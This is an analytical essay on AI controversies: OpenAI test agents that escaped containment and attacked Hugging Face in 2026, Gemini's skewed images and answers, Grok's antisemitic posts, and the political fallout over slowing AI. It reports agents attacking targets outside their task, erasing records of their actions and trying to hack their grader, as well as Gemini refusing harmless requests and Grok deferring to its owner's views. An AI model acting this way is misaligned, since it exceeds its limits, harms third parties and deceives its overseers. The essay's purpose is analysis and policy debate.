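People can also be alarmed about AI companies without believing anything the companies say about the future. In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks.

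OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) calls the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". In a later statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, the company referred to dangerous actions "that no human directed". Some of the models tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion.

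The computer scientist Cal Newport used the incident that September to argue for intervention against the leading AI companies. His essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". But he calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and compares them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest.

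Newport is more certain about the limits of AI than his evidence justifies. He says superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations" away without naming them. But his argument about present harm doesn't depend on that claim. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of another such attack within a year, that it would cause 10 units of damage, and that better isolation of test systems would prevent half of it. Better isolation would then prevent an expected 0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3 units of damage, which isn't far below the 5 units in the catastrophe example. OpenAI itself expects incidents of this kind to become more common.

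The attack also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that badly behaved systems will fail in testing before anyone trusts them with something important. These models did misbehave in testing, but the test itself harmed another company. People can ask for safer tests without first settling what the incident implies about future AI.

Newport thinks the companies are driven by an ideology and are "far too weird" to reform themselves. That may be true of some people there, but Narayanan and Kapoor have a more ordinary explanation for why companies neglect safety. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators all cut corners on safety while other people suffered the consequences, and stopped when regulation made the companies bear those consequences themselves. Similarly, Hugging Face suffered some of the consequences of OpenAI's experiment.

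Legislators could make developers liable for damage that their tests cause, or require inspections of the most dangerous tests, without first agreeing about superintelligence. A review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against the harms of today's AI and its near successors.

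## Reading a product's faults as a sign of future danger

The attack on Hugging Face harmed another company. Most product faults, meaning unwanted behaviour in a released AI product that becomes a public controversy, look much less serious. A chatbot draws something absurd or posts something vile, people share screenshots, and the developer apologises. Some critics still treat these faults as early signs of catastrophe, because the same developer expects to build something far more powerful. Critics made this argument about Google's Gemini in February 2024 and about xAI's Grok in July 2025. Gemini seemed biased to the left, while Grok praised Hitler, so comparing the two cases helps show how much people's alarm depends on their politics.

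### What Gemini drew and wrote

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to make pictures of people. Users soon noticed that it often avoided depicting white people, even when historical accuracy required it. The Washington Post (2024) reports that one request for a portrait of an American founding father produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Econlib (2024) describes a request for a German soldier of 1943 that produced what looked like a very young man, an Asian woman, a Black man and a female medic. Other users got Black Vikings and a female pope.

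Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread the pictures on X, and the *New York Post* put one on its front page. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making images of people.

It is unclear how common the fault was. Before the shutdown, a reporter for The Washington Post tried six everyday requests, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a handsome man, and Gemini drew white people. Users had little reason to share unsurprising pictures, such as one of a white Viking, so the viral examples probably made the fault look more common than it was.

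Gemini's written answers were uneven too. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, a *New York Times* column (Douthat, 2024), collected examples that other people had reported. Gemini would make a case for having no children but not for having a large family. It refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras, but described cannibalism as an issue with many shades of grey. In the most famous exchange, it told a user that it would not misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

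In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it misread them as sensitive.

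Raghavan's explanation covered the pictures but not the written answers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was blunter, telling staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable", according to a memo that NPR (2024) reviewed.

Raghavan also didn't say how the tuning worked. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to a request before sending it to the image model, without telling the user. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, suggested to The Washington Post that the system might instead make ten pictures, sort them by skin tone and show the user four from the darker end. Either method would change the results without changing what the model had learned in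 training.

In late August, Google began letting Gemini generate images of people again, starting with paying users. By then the company had a new image model and had added tests and clearer rules for the product, according to Google's *New in Gemini*.

### Douthat's three reactions

Douthat, a conservative, described three ways to react. Many conservatives felt vindicated because they had long suspected that people at Google disapproved of anything associated with whiteness. They assumed that the company's other products had a subtler form of the same bias.

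Other people were amused, including the singer Grimes, who called Gemini's output a "masterpiece of performance art". Google has rivals, so anyone who dislikes its chatbot can enjoy its mistakes and use another one.

Douthat's third reaction is that "a lot depends on where you think A.I. is going". If AI remains a better search engine and a writer of mediocre essays, a company that uses it to push an ideology won't achieve much. But the people building Gemini imagine that they are making "something nearly godlike", and Douthat thinks the pictures become less funny the more seriously one takes this idea. He thinks "fools and commissars" in charge of a chatbot embarrass their company, but he would not want them to create something with godlike power.

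He doesn't set this out as a formal argument, but it has four steps:

1. Developers may build AI with something close to godlike power.
2. The fault reveals something about the developer's values, competence or methods.
3. Whatever it reveals will still be there when the AI is that powerful.
4. In an AI that powerful, it would do enormous harm.

Suppose someone gives the first step a 30 percent chance and, assuming each earlier step holds, gives the others 80, 40 and 50 percent. The chance that all four hold is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 5 percent. Someone who gives the first step only 3 percent but agrees on the rest gets about 0.5 percent. Douthat is therefore right that a lot depends on where AI is going. But a lot also depends on the other steps, which a developer's claims about future power don't support.

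The Gemini pictures don't support the first step either. A chatbot's picture of an Asian woman in a Nazi uniform is hardly evidence that AI will become extremely powerful. AI systems' achievements in mathematics and programming since Douthat wrote have made that step more plausible.

### What the fault showed about Google

Google wanted more variety in its pictures, as Raghavan admitted, but it almost certainly didn't want Black Nazis, which pleased neither side. In *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Brown (2024) agreed with critics who thought Google had overcorrected for older technology that favoured white faces. Google's image searches for "professional hairstyles", for example, had once shown mostly white people.

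Other companies, with different owners and cultures, had used much the same remedy. OpenAI began adding hidden terms to requests in July 2022, after people complained that its image generator, DALL-E 2, usually drew chief executives as white men. Ars Technica noticed something similar in Meta's image generator in December 2023. The fault is therefore weaker evidence of a peculiar ideology at Google than it first seems.

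OpenAI didn't have its own image generator under control either. Albergotti (2024) tested DALL-E a few days after the Gemini affair and reported the results in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*. OpenAI's rules required a mixture of people, but a request for orthopaedic surgeons produced five white men. DALL-E refused to draw a beautiful white model, and when asked for a beautiful Black model, it drew women who weren't Black.

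Hidden words in picture requests can't explain why Gemini argued for childlessness but not for large families. Someone's assumptions presumably got into those answers, through the text Gemini was trained on, the people who rated its replies or the rules Google wrote. We can't tell which from the answers alone. Douthat treats the answers as signs of an underlying worldview, which is the best part of his case against Google. But he relies on a handful of screenshots from people who were looking for embarrassing answers.

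Haste probably explains much of the problem. Othman Laraki, a former Google product manager whom Albergotti quotes, thought Google was suddenly trying to innovate as fast as a start-up after years of moving slowly. Typing "Viking" into Gemini a few times before the launch could have revealed the problem.

For someone who worries about losing control of AI, it is in some ways worse if Google didn't mean to produce those pictures. New managers could reverse a deliberate choice, but an accident would mean that one of the richest companies in the world released a product without noticing that it did something absurd.

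### Whether the fault would last

Google removed the image feature within about three weeks of launching it and restored a revised version six months later. Musk predicted, in a post that EssentiallySports quotes, that Google would fix its AI "to be less obvious" but that "the bias will still be in there".

Two years later, in February 2026, Christopher Stanley, a security engineer at Musk's company X, asked three chatbots the question about Jenner and the apocalypse and allowed them only a one-word answer. Gemini and ChatGPT still answered no, and Grok answered yes, according to The Western Journal's *Chilling*, a partisan commentary. Stanley works for one of the competitors and published only one answer from each chatbot, but his screenshots are some evidence that a fault can remain after the scandal about it has passed when the developer doesn't think it matters much.

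Competition is the usual remedy for a bad product. Brown wanted a market of chatbots with different sensibilities, and LeCun, then at Meta, compared a variety of AI assistants to a free and diverse press. But customers can respond only to the faults they notice, and competition probably made Google hurry. Competition would also fail in the situation Douthat fears, in which one company has built something close to a god. People can stop using a chatbot that lectures them, but they might have no alternative to a system that powerful.

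Making a model more capable would fix some faults. A model that knows more history is less likely to draw a Viking inaccurately by mistake. But Gemini's image model could presumably draw a white soldier, and was apparently instructed through the hidden wording to draw something else. A more capable model might ignore a foolish instruction or carry it out more thoroughly. As a system improves, the gaps in its knowledge should shrink, but a mistake in what its developer asks for can do more damage.

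The Gemini affair is decent evidence that Google tested its product badly and that developers in 2024 had crude ways of controlling what their systems did. Pachocki's admission in September 2026 that no lab has solved alignment is much better evidence about whether developers still lack control.

### Musk's "woke AI" argument

Musk made a more extreme version of the argument in autumn 2023, before Gemini could generate images of people. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI might absorb the values Musk blamed for the decline of downtown San Francisco and decide that humanity should go extinct. The Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* notes that he didn't explain how an AI would bring this about.

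On 25 February 2024, Elon Musk called Gemini's answer about Caitlyn Jenner "extremely alarming" because Gemini would be at the heart of every Google product. On 15 March, he wrote that an AI programmed to push for diversity at all costs, "as Google Gemini was", would do whatever it could to achieve that, "potentially even killing people" (quoted by Benzinga). He repeated the argument to Joe Rogan in late 2025, asking listeners to imagine an AI that thinks diversity matters most and then to "assume that becomes omnipotent" (quoted by SPORTbible).

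The general point about single-minded goals is sound. An AI that manages a firm of 80 men and 20 women, and is told only to make the numbers equal, could hire 60 women or dismiss 60 men. If it were powerful enough, it could also kill 60 men, which would meet its goal equally well. The same problem arises with goals unrelated to diversity. For example, an AI told only to shorten a hospital's waiting list could kill the patients. The danger comes from combining great power with a goal that leaves out nearly everything people care about, as in the paperclip thought experiment.

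Musk's claim about Gemini is much weaker, because Google had not programmed Gemini to seek diversity at all costs. Google had also tuned it to avoid violent and sexual images, and it drew white people for The Washington Post's reporter. A system built to put diversity above everything else would not have done that. The image tool applied a clumsy rule about pictures in the wrong place, which is a different fault from pursuing a goal by any means. As far as anyone outside Google knows, it had no plan to make the world more diverse.

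The answer about Jenner looks more like what Musk feared, since it ranked not misgendering someone above saving billions of lives. But Daily Dot (2024) reported that Musk's own chatbot, Grok, had given nearly the same answer. When the technology writer Robert Graham asked it the question, its answer was that one should not misgender Jenner or anyone else "to stop a nuclear apocalypse or for any other reason". Other people got a longer answer with the same conclusion.

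Musk had promoted Grok as the alternative to "woke" AI, so its developers almost certainly weren't trying to produce this reply. If a chatbot has a 90 percent chance of answering no when its company shares the ideology, and an 80 percent chance when its company opposes it, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. On those made-up figures, the answer is very weak evidence of what Google's staff believe. More likely, developers trained their chatbots on similar text and taught them to avoid offence, but didn't teach them that a nuclear war is worse. ChatGPT had failed a similar question in 2023, when it said that nobody should use a racial slur, even to prevent a nuclear war.

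A rule applied without regard to proportion would be dangerous in an AI that made real decisions, so the part of Musk's argument about methods holds, but it also applied to his own company. Grok answered no in 2024 and yes in 2026, which suggests that a developer can correct a particular answer if it wants to. This doesn't show that Grok would weigh an unfamiliar choice any better.

Musk's remedy is to make AI "maximally truth-seeking", which he has called the only approach to safety that would work. This goal has the same flaw if it is taken as literally as he takes diversity, because an AI that sought truth at all costs would have a reason to perform horrible experiments on people. Musk presumably wants ordinary decency as well as truth, just as Google wanted accuracy as well as diversity. He also had a competing product to sell. Ars Technica reported that, in the week of the scandal, he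 posted a cartoon in which his company's logo stood beside "Maximum truth-seeking", while those of OpenAI and Gemini stood beside "Woke Racist".

### Grok in July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Four days later Grok, which replies publicly to people on X, praised Hitler, repeated conspiracy theories about Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day Musk presented a new model, Grok 4, as "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", according to *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025). He called the speed of progress "a little terrifying" and repeated his plan to put Grok into Tesla's humanoid robots.

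Douthat's first step therefore applies to xAI as well as it did to Google, since xAI was promising immense power the day after the fault. xAI was also unusually open about the cause, so the second step is easier to check than it was for Gemini. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company blamed an update containing old code that should no longer have been in use. The company said the underlying language model was not at fault.

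According to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI's staff then experimented with different versions of the instructions to find the ones responsible. They identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Under these instructions, Grok answered extremists in kind.

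xAI fixed this fault in about 16 hours, though only by going back to an earlier version, according to 80,000 Hours' *If we can't control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?*. But it is unsettling that three ordinary sentences could turn a fairly neutral chatbot into one that praised Hitler, and that nobody at xAI found out before the public did. Marcus, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, inferred that the company's main method of alignment was trial and error. He also pointed out that most other large chatbots don't talk like this unless a user works much harder to make them.

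This kind of fault had appeared before, though the details differed. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day users had baited it into praising Hitler. Nine years later, a developer again let strangers on the same site influence a chatbot's tone. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also reports that in May 2025 Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed that on "an unauthorized modification" to its instructions.

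In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz counted July's posts as the third incident at xAI, each worse than the last. Repetition matters a great deal for Douthat's third step. If careless developers have such scandals three times as often as careful ones, one scandal triples the odds that a developer is careless, and three independent scandals multiply those odds by 27. xAI's incidents weren't fully independent, so the true figure is lower, but they are still much better evidence of a lasting problem than Google's one bad month. xAI also released Grok 4 without the kind of safety report other leading developers publish (Fortune, 2025).

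Carelessness may not fully explain such faults. Marcus cites evidence that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering, once about pizza. Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025), academics at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, were alarmed because the techniques developers use to make AI harmless could also make it serve an owner's ideology. Their concern is Douthat's fear of commissars with the politics reversed. Unlike an inaccurate depiction of a Viking, such deference would clearly get worse as AI became more powerful, because an AI that defers to one man gives him whatever power it has.

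80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made Douthat's argument in the title of its piece and added a reason why competition might not help: "We're only as safe as our least safe AI company." If one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, the others couldn't prevent it by behaving well, and customers who had left that developer would suffer too. This is a serious answer to people who were merely amused, but it assumes that a careless company can also build one of the most powerful systems. That is less certain, because controlling a system is part of making it useful.

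Marcus's reaction is the most surprising, because he doubts that AGI is near. In May 2025 he thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that AI would cause human extinction, and in July he put the chance at about 3 percent. Raising an estimate from 0.3 percent to 3 percent, for example, requires evidence that is about ten times more likely if AI is going to wipe people out than if it isn't. A day of offensive posts can't be such strong evidence.

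Marcus's argument relies more on Musk, who had military ambitions, devoted followers, plans for billions of robots and imperfect control of his AI. Musk had said at the launch that if AI turned out to be bad for humanity, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Marcus wrote that an AI could do great damage in such hands without being very smart. But he thought that Grok was a long way from AGI and that the billion robots almost certainly wouldn't arrive that decade. Those two points make even 3 percent look high.

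### Who was alarmed, and by which fault

Musk expected AI to become immensely powerful in both cases, so his reactions are the most useful to compare. When Gemini misbehaved, he warned that such an AI might kill people. When Grok misbehaved, he said it had been too compliant and too eager to please its users, and he launched the next version on schedule. The difference must come from his politics or his ownership of Grok, since he had the same expectations about AI's power both times.

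Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in July 2025 because their chatbots had given what he considered misleading answers about antisemitism. Three of them had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, according to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Evotek's *Missouri AG Probes Google AI for Alleged Political Bias* gives the date of the letter to Google as 9 July. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had praised Hitler the day before, but Bailey did not write to xAI. His office had probably drafted the letters before Grok's posts, but it still had a day to add one to xAI.

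Politics doesn't fully explain the reactions to Gemini. Only some of the people who disliked its answers, such as Douthat, reasoned from what AI might become. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, focused on the power Google already had. According to Fortune (2024), he thought the affair showed the risk of leaving so much to the whims of a few engineers at a company with a vast store of personal data. Brown, a libertarian, thought people should "chill out a little" while developers fixed the technology, and worried more about what politicians would do.

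Grok 4 also frightened people who had no quarrel with Musk's politics. In The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck called 2025 "the last year that we have before things get really weird". He was worried about how capable the new model was said to be. The record of a House hearing on 16 July includes the article.

A handful of prominent people are too few to show what moves the public. But in these cases, politics seems to have influenced which fault people noticed, and their expectations of how powerful AI would become seem to have influenced how serious they thought it was. The two faults didn't deserve equal alarm, because Grok's praise of Hitler was worse than Gemini's inaccurate drawings of soldiers, and xAI had a worse record than Google. Still, a fair critic of either product should have been willing to ask what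 the other's faults revealed about its maker.

### Demands for documents and the order on "woke AI"

Officials who acted on the Gemini affair said little about how powerful AI might become. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Google's parent company for all its documents about the inputs and content moderation behind Gemini, including any about promoting diversity.

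Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, sent Google fifteen questions on 28 February 2024. He asked which employees had made each design choice, and asked for internal messages about diversity and for the company's communications about AI with the Biden administration and the Chinese government. The letter, published by the Montana Department of Justice (2024), rests on consumer protection and civil rights law. Google had promised "high-quality and accurate" information, so a deliberately biased product might deceive its customers. Ordering staff to build a system that discriminated by race might also create a hostile workplace. Neither complaint depends on AI improving further.

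Knudsen was quick to suspect hidden political motives. He suspected that Gemini had refused to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre to please China, but Brown reports that when someone asked for a picture of the massacre, the stated reason for refusing was that Gemini couldn't show real-world violence. Knudsen also suggested that the White House had pressed Google at a meeting in May 2023 and "then issued" its guidelines on fairness in AI, but the White House had published them in October 2022.

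On 23 July 2025, seventeen months after the pictures appeared, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* and said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Michigan Public, 2025). The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Neutrality means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

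*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) plainly draws on the Gemini affair, though it names no company. Its three examples are a model that changed the race or sex of the pope, the founding fathers and Vikings, a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a model that would not misgender someone to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It attributes the first to how the model "was trained", whereas Mitchell and Ars Technica thought Google had probably altered requests or results after training. It doesn't mention Grok, although Grok had praised Hitler fifteen days earlier.

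The order also doesn't mention superhuman AI. It calls diversity policies an "existential threat" to "reliable AI", not to humanity. Its closest statement to a forecast is that AI will play a critical role in how Americans learn, get information and go about their lives. That is an argument about influence over what people believe, and it is much closer to the conservative reaction Douthat described first than to his own.

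The order's remedies are also modest. It says the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers can buy, and it lets a supplier meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the instructions it gives its model. xAI had already published Grok's instructions in May 2025, after the "white genocide" episode, but that did not prevent the July posts.

The order also allows exceptions for national security systems. Someone who feared that a biased AI might one day kill people would want the strictest rules for those systems, since they are the closest to weapons. Marcus had noted earlier that month that the Defense Department was starting to use Grok. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Musk later made a deal for the military to run Grok on classified systems, despite concerns within the government about its security.

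## How governments have reacted to the claims

The order on "woke AI" was about what chatbots tell people. By September 2026 developers were making a much bigger claim to governments, that AI might soon be powerful enough to escape human control. Officials who doubt both the power and the danger can ignore the companies, those who believe only that AI may become powerful have a reason to speed up its development, and those who also believe it may be dangerous have a reason to seek control of it. The same official can also react in several ways at once. In a series of posts on 14 September, President Trump dismissed the danger, insisted on staying ahead of China and took credit for restraining one of the companies.

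### Amodei's call to slow down

By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, and that Altman had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

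On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the good of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them.

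Amodei worried that "in 6–12 months" a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast covers mid-March to mid-September 2027, but he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of this, so an uneventful 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong. Researchers could still test the capability by releasing agents into a sealed copy of a large network, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does on a small scale.

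The forecast sounded stranger in the news. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the words about taking over the entire internet but leaves out the part about a botnet, which is something criminals have run for decades, though never one nearly that large.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He wrote that none of this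 meant halting the training of new models.

He also explained why he had thought a pause made "little sense" in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under the rule for acting early, this amounts to a claim that the share of the loss averted by acting now had risen. It is a better argument for a slowdown than another estimate of the chance of doom, because he described what people would do with the time.

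Amodei wanted to slow down without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead. That is possible only if rivals slow down too, which requires the second and third steps. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, who may make a company more careful but don't slow anything by themselves.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman and Musk backed Amodei the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also promised to admit evaluators. Other technology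 leaders took offense at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, which are expected to arrive on time and not crash. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), he said people put up with serious failures in AI that they would never accept from an airline. But airlines all compete under the same rules, and the AI companies were asking for such rules from a government that didn't want to write them.

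### "Go ahead", and a lawsuit

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and still chaired the president's council on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. Because they were the frontier, he said, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to what they wanted in return. He accused them of seeking a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and an official approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

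Sacks had reason to be suspicious, because companies that are legally allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily end up discussing prices too. But his advice to agree ignores why such agreements fail.

Suppose two labs each gain 3 units if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. Each lab then does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, although both would prefer a joint slowdown. Promising to slow down doesn't change these numbers, but a penalty of 2 units for racing would. Breaking the agreement would then bring 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from keeping it. Somebody has to impose the penalty, and if the government won't and the companies arrange it among themselves, their arrangement looks very like a cartel.

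Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, on 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay. They argued that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

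US antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, but it generally allows a company to slow down by itself, even if its competitors happen to do the same. A judge might see nine hours of public endorsements as competitors reaching an agreement, or as several people responding to the same essay. The subscribers would probably also have to show that they had lost something, and any slowdown was hard to see from outside. In November, Anthropic reported record results for a new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

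Even a weak lawsuit costs money to fight, so this one gives some support to Amodei's claim that parts of his plan were "legally challenging". But it doesn't show that the companies need a full exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which safety talks are lawful without also allowing talks about prices or release dates.

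Sacks's preferred remedy, product liability, is an alternative to doing nothing. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat software sold by itself as a product under strict liability, which means that a victim doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. This suits damage like that at Hugging Face, where a victim can sue and a company can pay. It might even cover Amodei's botnet, because OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But nobody could sue after an extinction, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $1 trillion that risks causing $5 trillion of damage faces only a fifth of the cost.

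### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thought Amodei was sincere but should not be the one to pace the frontier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that the proposals all benefited Anthropic, which wanted the government to require its rivals to do the testing it already did. He added that the company was winning the race it complained about, and that its chief executive was "not worried enough to delay going public".

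Karpf objected mainly to the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government, which can impose huge fines, requires it. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argued that someone doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that would eventually apply to Anthropic. If the AI industry's own funders paid evaluators well, he argued, they would be no more independent than Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

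Pay is a less serious problem than Karpf suggests. Bank supervisors also earn much less than bankers, and some later work for banks, but a bank still has to answer their questions. His point about authority is much stronger. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR is short of staff and has no power over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. An evaluator in that position can still find things out, and could embarrass the company by leaving, but can't stop a training run.

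Amodei's essay calls on governments to make other frontier companies accept evaluators, and says that some kinds of coordination will need government support, so Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The two men differ more over who should write the rules. Karpf wants the Federal Trade Commission to enforce existing law aggressively and hold the companies liable for harm. This position is surprisingly close to that of Sacks, who also prefers liability and questioned METR's independence, although Sacks was defending an administration that didn't want new rules.

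Others saw the essay as business strategy. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors might well prefer a company that spent less on each new model. But a slowdown would also make it harder to justify Anthropic's existing commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Stocks slipped on the Monday after the essay at the prospect of slower AI construction.

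### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

In June, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. But Trump responded to the September essay in about a day. On 13 September, in Ireland, he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, and the next day he posted that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX".

He argued that a slowdown would please only China and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *‘I am the Hoax Buster’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. The posts that Stan and ABC News quote don't address either of Amodei's reasons, the faster progress or the attack on Hugging Face.

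Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question undermines his own argument, because if the rules really would bankrupt the companies, asking for them is evidence that their warnings are sincere. Industry leaders have sometimes asked for regulation they expected to survive. Philip Morris, for example, supported the 2009 law that put American tobacco under federal regulation, and smaller competitors complained that it would protect the company's lead. This is the same charge of regulatory capture, and because it assumes that the rules would help the big companies, Trump can't consistently make it while also saying that the rules would destroy them.

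Trump's allies had a third theory. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to competition from openly available models, according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Basu thinks Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement, and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it fits Trump's public statements. He called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, and later that month said AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution, so he had accepted the companies' claims about power almost in full even though he rejected their claims about danger.

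Vice President JD Vance and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, supported him, and Democrats called on Congress to act. At a conference in Los Angeles, Nvidia's Huang took a call on stage from Trump, who assured thousands of technology executives and investors over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump met AI leaders at the White House and presented a safety agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord also provides for outside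 evaluators, so Trump was endorsing a version of the first proposal in the essay he had dismissed as part of a hoax.

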